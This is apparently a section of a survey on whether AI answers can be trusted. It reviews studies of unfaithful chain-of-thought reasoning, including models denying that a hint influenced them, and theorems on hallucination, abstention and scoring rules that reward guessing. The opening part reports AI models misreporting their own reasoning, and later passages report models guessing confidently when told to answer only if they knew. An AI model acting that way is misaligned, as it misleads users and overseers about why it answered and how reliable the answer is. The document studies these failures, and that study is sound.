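### Explanations of the model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader may take this text as an account of how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers test this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, its reasoning should mention the hint. In a 2025 study cited by *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in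 which a hint changed a model's answer but the model wrote that it had not seen the hint.

Studies of models' internal activity found similar problems. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a plausible argument for a given answer, while its internal activity showed that it had reached the answer differently. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) explains that models can also correct a mistake internally without changing the written steps, which leaves an error in the written argument even though the final answer is right.

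More encouragingly, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three reasoning models acknowledged such influences much more often than ordinary models did. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the written steps tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem. At other times, a model may reach its answer long before it stops writing.

An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, can still certify the answer if the reader can check every step, as in a short calculation. But suppose a model recommends a drug and gives the patient's age as the reason. A doctor could test that explanation by changing the age and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Even if the explanation passed this test, the drug could still be the wrong one.

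## Do theorems rule out reliable generation or error detection?

Several papers offer proofs that language models cannot avoid hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Each proof relies on assumptions that may not hold for a system that can decline to answer, look things up or use a checker. If the proofs applied to every system, no certificate or threshold could make an answer reliable.

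### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They assumed that the text contains no errors and looked at facts that follow from no rule, such as people's birthdays. They proved that a model that imitates the text well must invent such facts at a rate close to the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the text.

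Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, described earlier for answers sampled from a model, about 20% of new statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday isn't in the training text.

A model that matches its source makes 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays never appeared in the text. The text gives no information about these dates, so the model picks one of 365 and is wrong 364 times out of 365. About 19.9% of its birthday statements are therefore false. None of these errors concern the 200 birthdays that appeared once, which the model can memorise.

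"Matching" here means calibration. Taken together, the statements to which the model gives a probability above some cut-off should be as common in real text as in the model's output. Pretraining encourages this because, if the model produced such statements too rarely, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its training score.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), has the same bound. With probability at least 99%,

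error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves 18% − δ. With a million examples, the third term alone subtracts about 12 points. For yes-or-no questions, E is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

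The proof shows that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose the model sorts an equal mixture of true birthday statements and random false ones by accepting those it gives a high enough probability. It can only guess on the 20% of statements that concern unseen birthdays, so it misclassifies about half of these, or 10% of the mixture. By the theorem, the rate of false output is at least roughly twice this figure, which again gives 20%.

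The original theorem also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without a further assumption about these statements' probabilities, the error term grows with the size of the training text until the bound gives no information.

Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get sums wrong, because sums follow rules. They also found none for it to invent references to articles, because most references appear in many places. The invented sources described in the previous section must therefore have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

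A model can avoid the bound by saying "I don't know" more often than its training text does. Suppose it gives the birthdays it has seen and says "I don't know" for all others. It makes no errors, but it is no longer calibrated. It gives a high probability to everything it writes, yet those replies make up only 80% of the real statements, so δ is 20%. This cancels the 20% in the bound.

Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Their example of a system that never hallucinates uses a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, and otherwise says "I don't know". A system can also avoid hallucinating birth dates for people listed in a register of births, either by looking up the dates or by using a checker that compares each date with the register.

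### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later stages of training could teach a model to decline whenever it doesn't know. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame such guessing on the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores higher on average than declining.

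They propose giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong one. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, which does not fit the formula.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline. The rule described earlier, with t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer, leads to the same decisions on a different scale.

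An "open rubric" states the penalty in the instructions for each question. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to adopt this, because a few specialised hallucination tests would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. Stating the penalty also makes comparisons fairer. If a test leaves it out, a cautious model may score best at one value of t and a model that guesses more may score best at another. If the instructions include t, a single model can adjust to it and could score best at every value.

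*Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"* describes a test of this proposal on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When t was 0.75 or 0.9, all four models scored worse than a model that always abstains. By the formula above, fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give at t = 0.75 were right. An open rubric removes the reward for guessing, but models still have to learn to judge how likely their answers are to be right.

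The experiments also included a simple safeguard, which asks the model each question twice and replies "I don't know" if the answers disagree. The safeguard can only remove answers, so it can never raise a model's expected accuracy, however many errors it prevents. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore have no reason to use it. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, though, it raises the score if it removes more than one wrong answer for every three right ones.

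Better tests may not be enough if users also reward guessing. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing useful. An external threshold avoids this incentive because the model doesn't control whether the user sees its answer.

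### Learning from true statements alone

Other theorems are about what an algorithm could learn from true statements, given unlimited time and computing power. The algorithm starts with a list of possible worlds, each with its own infinite set of true statements. It then sees the true statements of one world, one at a time. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every such list, some algorithm eventually produces only new true statements.

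Suppose there is an endless numbered list of statements, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. An algorithm can always choose a number higher than any it has seen or used before, so it will produce the false statement at most once, and everything after that will be true. But it never returns to the numbers it skipped, so it leaves out many true statements. To cover them all, it would need to know which statement, if any, is false, but a statement that has not yet appeared might be false or might just come later.

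Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this trade-off is common. For most lists of worlds, no generator in a large class that includes models that write text piece by piece can learn to avoid false statements and still be able to produce every unseen true one. The theorem doesn't rule out abstention, because a system that declines to answer gives up the ability to produce some true statements, and few users need a model that could produce all of them. Kalavasis and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never hallucinates because it only writes "I am a language model".

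*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a looser standard that allows an algorithm to keep making errors forever if their long-run share of its output is at most β. This is closer to the error targets that conformal methods use.

Detecting errors from true statements alone is also hard. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, considered a detector that sees true statements, can check what a model can produce, and must decide whether any of that output is false. If the model can produce every statement on the numbered list, it hallucinates only if one of them is false, and no number of true examples can show whether one is.

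They proved that such a detector exists only if an algorithm could identify the real world from the same examples, which is rarely possible. The proof turns a detector into a method for finding the real world by going through a list of possible worlds and treating each as if it were a model's output. True examples rule out the worlds that lack them, and the detector rules out the worlds that contain false statements. Eventually, the first world left on the list is the real one.

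Detection becomes possible if the examples include false statements labelled as false. The detector can check whether the model is able to produce any of them, and if the model hallucinates at all, one of its false statements will eventually appear among the labelled examples. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that false examples also make it possible to combine accuracy with full variety. A database or checker that recognises false statements would supply the same information.

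This supports the use of labelled mistakes in calibration, but the theorem's guarantee is much weaker than a conformal one. It puts no limit on how long detection may take, so finding no errors so far does not show that there are none. The labels must all be correct and must eventually cover every possible statement. Even then, the detector's verdict applies to everything the model can produce, not to whether a particular answer is right.

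### The computability argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the broadest claim, that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. The proof numbers all the models and all the questions, then defines the right answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the right answer to each question must also differ from the answers of all lower-numbered models, each model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

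A program could compute these "right" answers, so the result does not depend on questions that no computer can answer. But the answers are right only because the proof defines them that way. If the first model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the proof uses a world in which the capital is another city. The theorem therefore shows that every model would be wrong in some possible world, though not necessarily in ours.

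Infinitely many errors can also be too rare to matter. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) notes by analogy that computers are very useful although there are infinitely many functions they cannot compute. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly any user would notice.

Xu and colleagues define a hallucination as any reply other than the right answer, so "I don't know" counts as one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) instead treats refusal as incompleteness, which is a better description for a reader who wants to avoid false answers. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they argue that a model that answers even one question outside its training data will be wrong about it in some world.

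That is true, but it means only that examples prove nothing about a new question unless one assumes some connection between them. The certificates for classifiers depend on such an assumption when they require the true rule to belong to a known class. Xu and colleagues also state that their theorem does not apply to models with external knowledge, such as a database, because these models receive information about the right answers beyond their training examples. Adding a second language model as a checker does not escape the theorem, since the two together count as one model. A system that shows only answers with a valid Lean proof can avoid errors, but it has to decline to answer when it has no such proof.

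### Limits on systems that may decline

Imamura's result does apply to systems that may abstain, because it concerns programs that reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to every question in a finite time. In a formal theory such as arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and others have neither. No program can say "yes" to every statement with a proof and "no" to every statement with a disproof, whatever it does with the others. A system that never gives a wrong answer must therefore decline some questions that the theory settles. It must decline infinitely many of them, because if there were only finitely many, a programmer could add the missing answers by hand.

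A program could search for a proof and a disproof at the same time, and would eventually find one if either existed. For a statement with neither, it would search forever. A system that must always reply has to stop searching at some point, and any rule for when to stop will cut off some searches that would have succeeded. The limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can in principle settle every statement. Imamura notes that the result follows from long-established mathematics, and does not estimate how often real systems make errors.

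The theorem limits which questions a reliable system can answer, Kotte's abstention floor limits how often it can answer, and Vovk's theorem limits what a method can promise for each input without assumptions about the data. The bound in Nature allows a model to say "I don't know", but constrains the model only if it stays close to calibration. None of these results forces a system to give a false answer if it can decline whenever it lacks a proof or a reliable source. They don't establish how many everyday questions such a system could answer, because that depends on which proofs and sources it can find.
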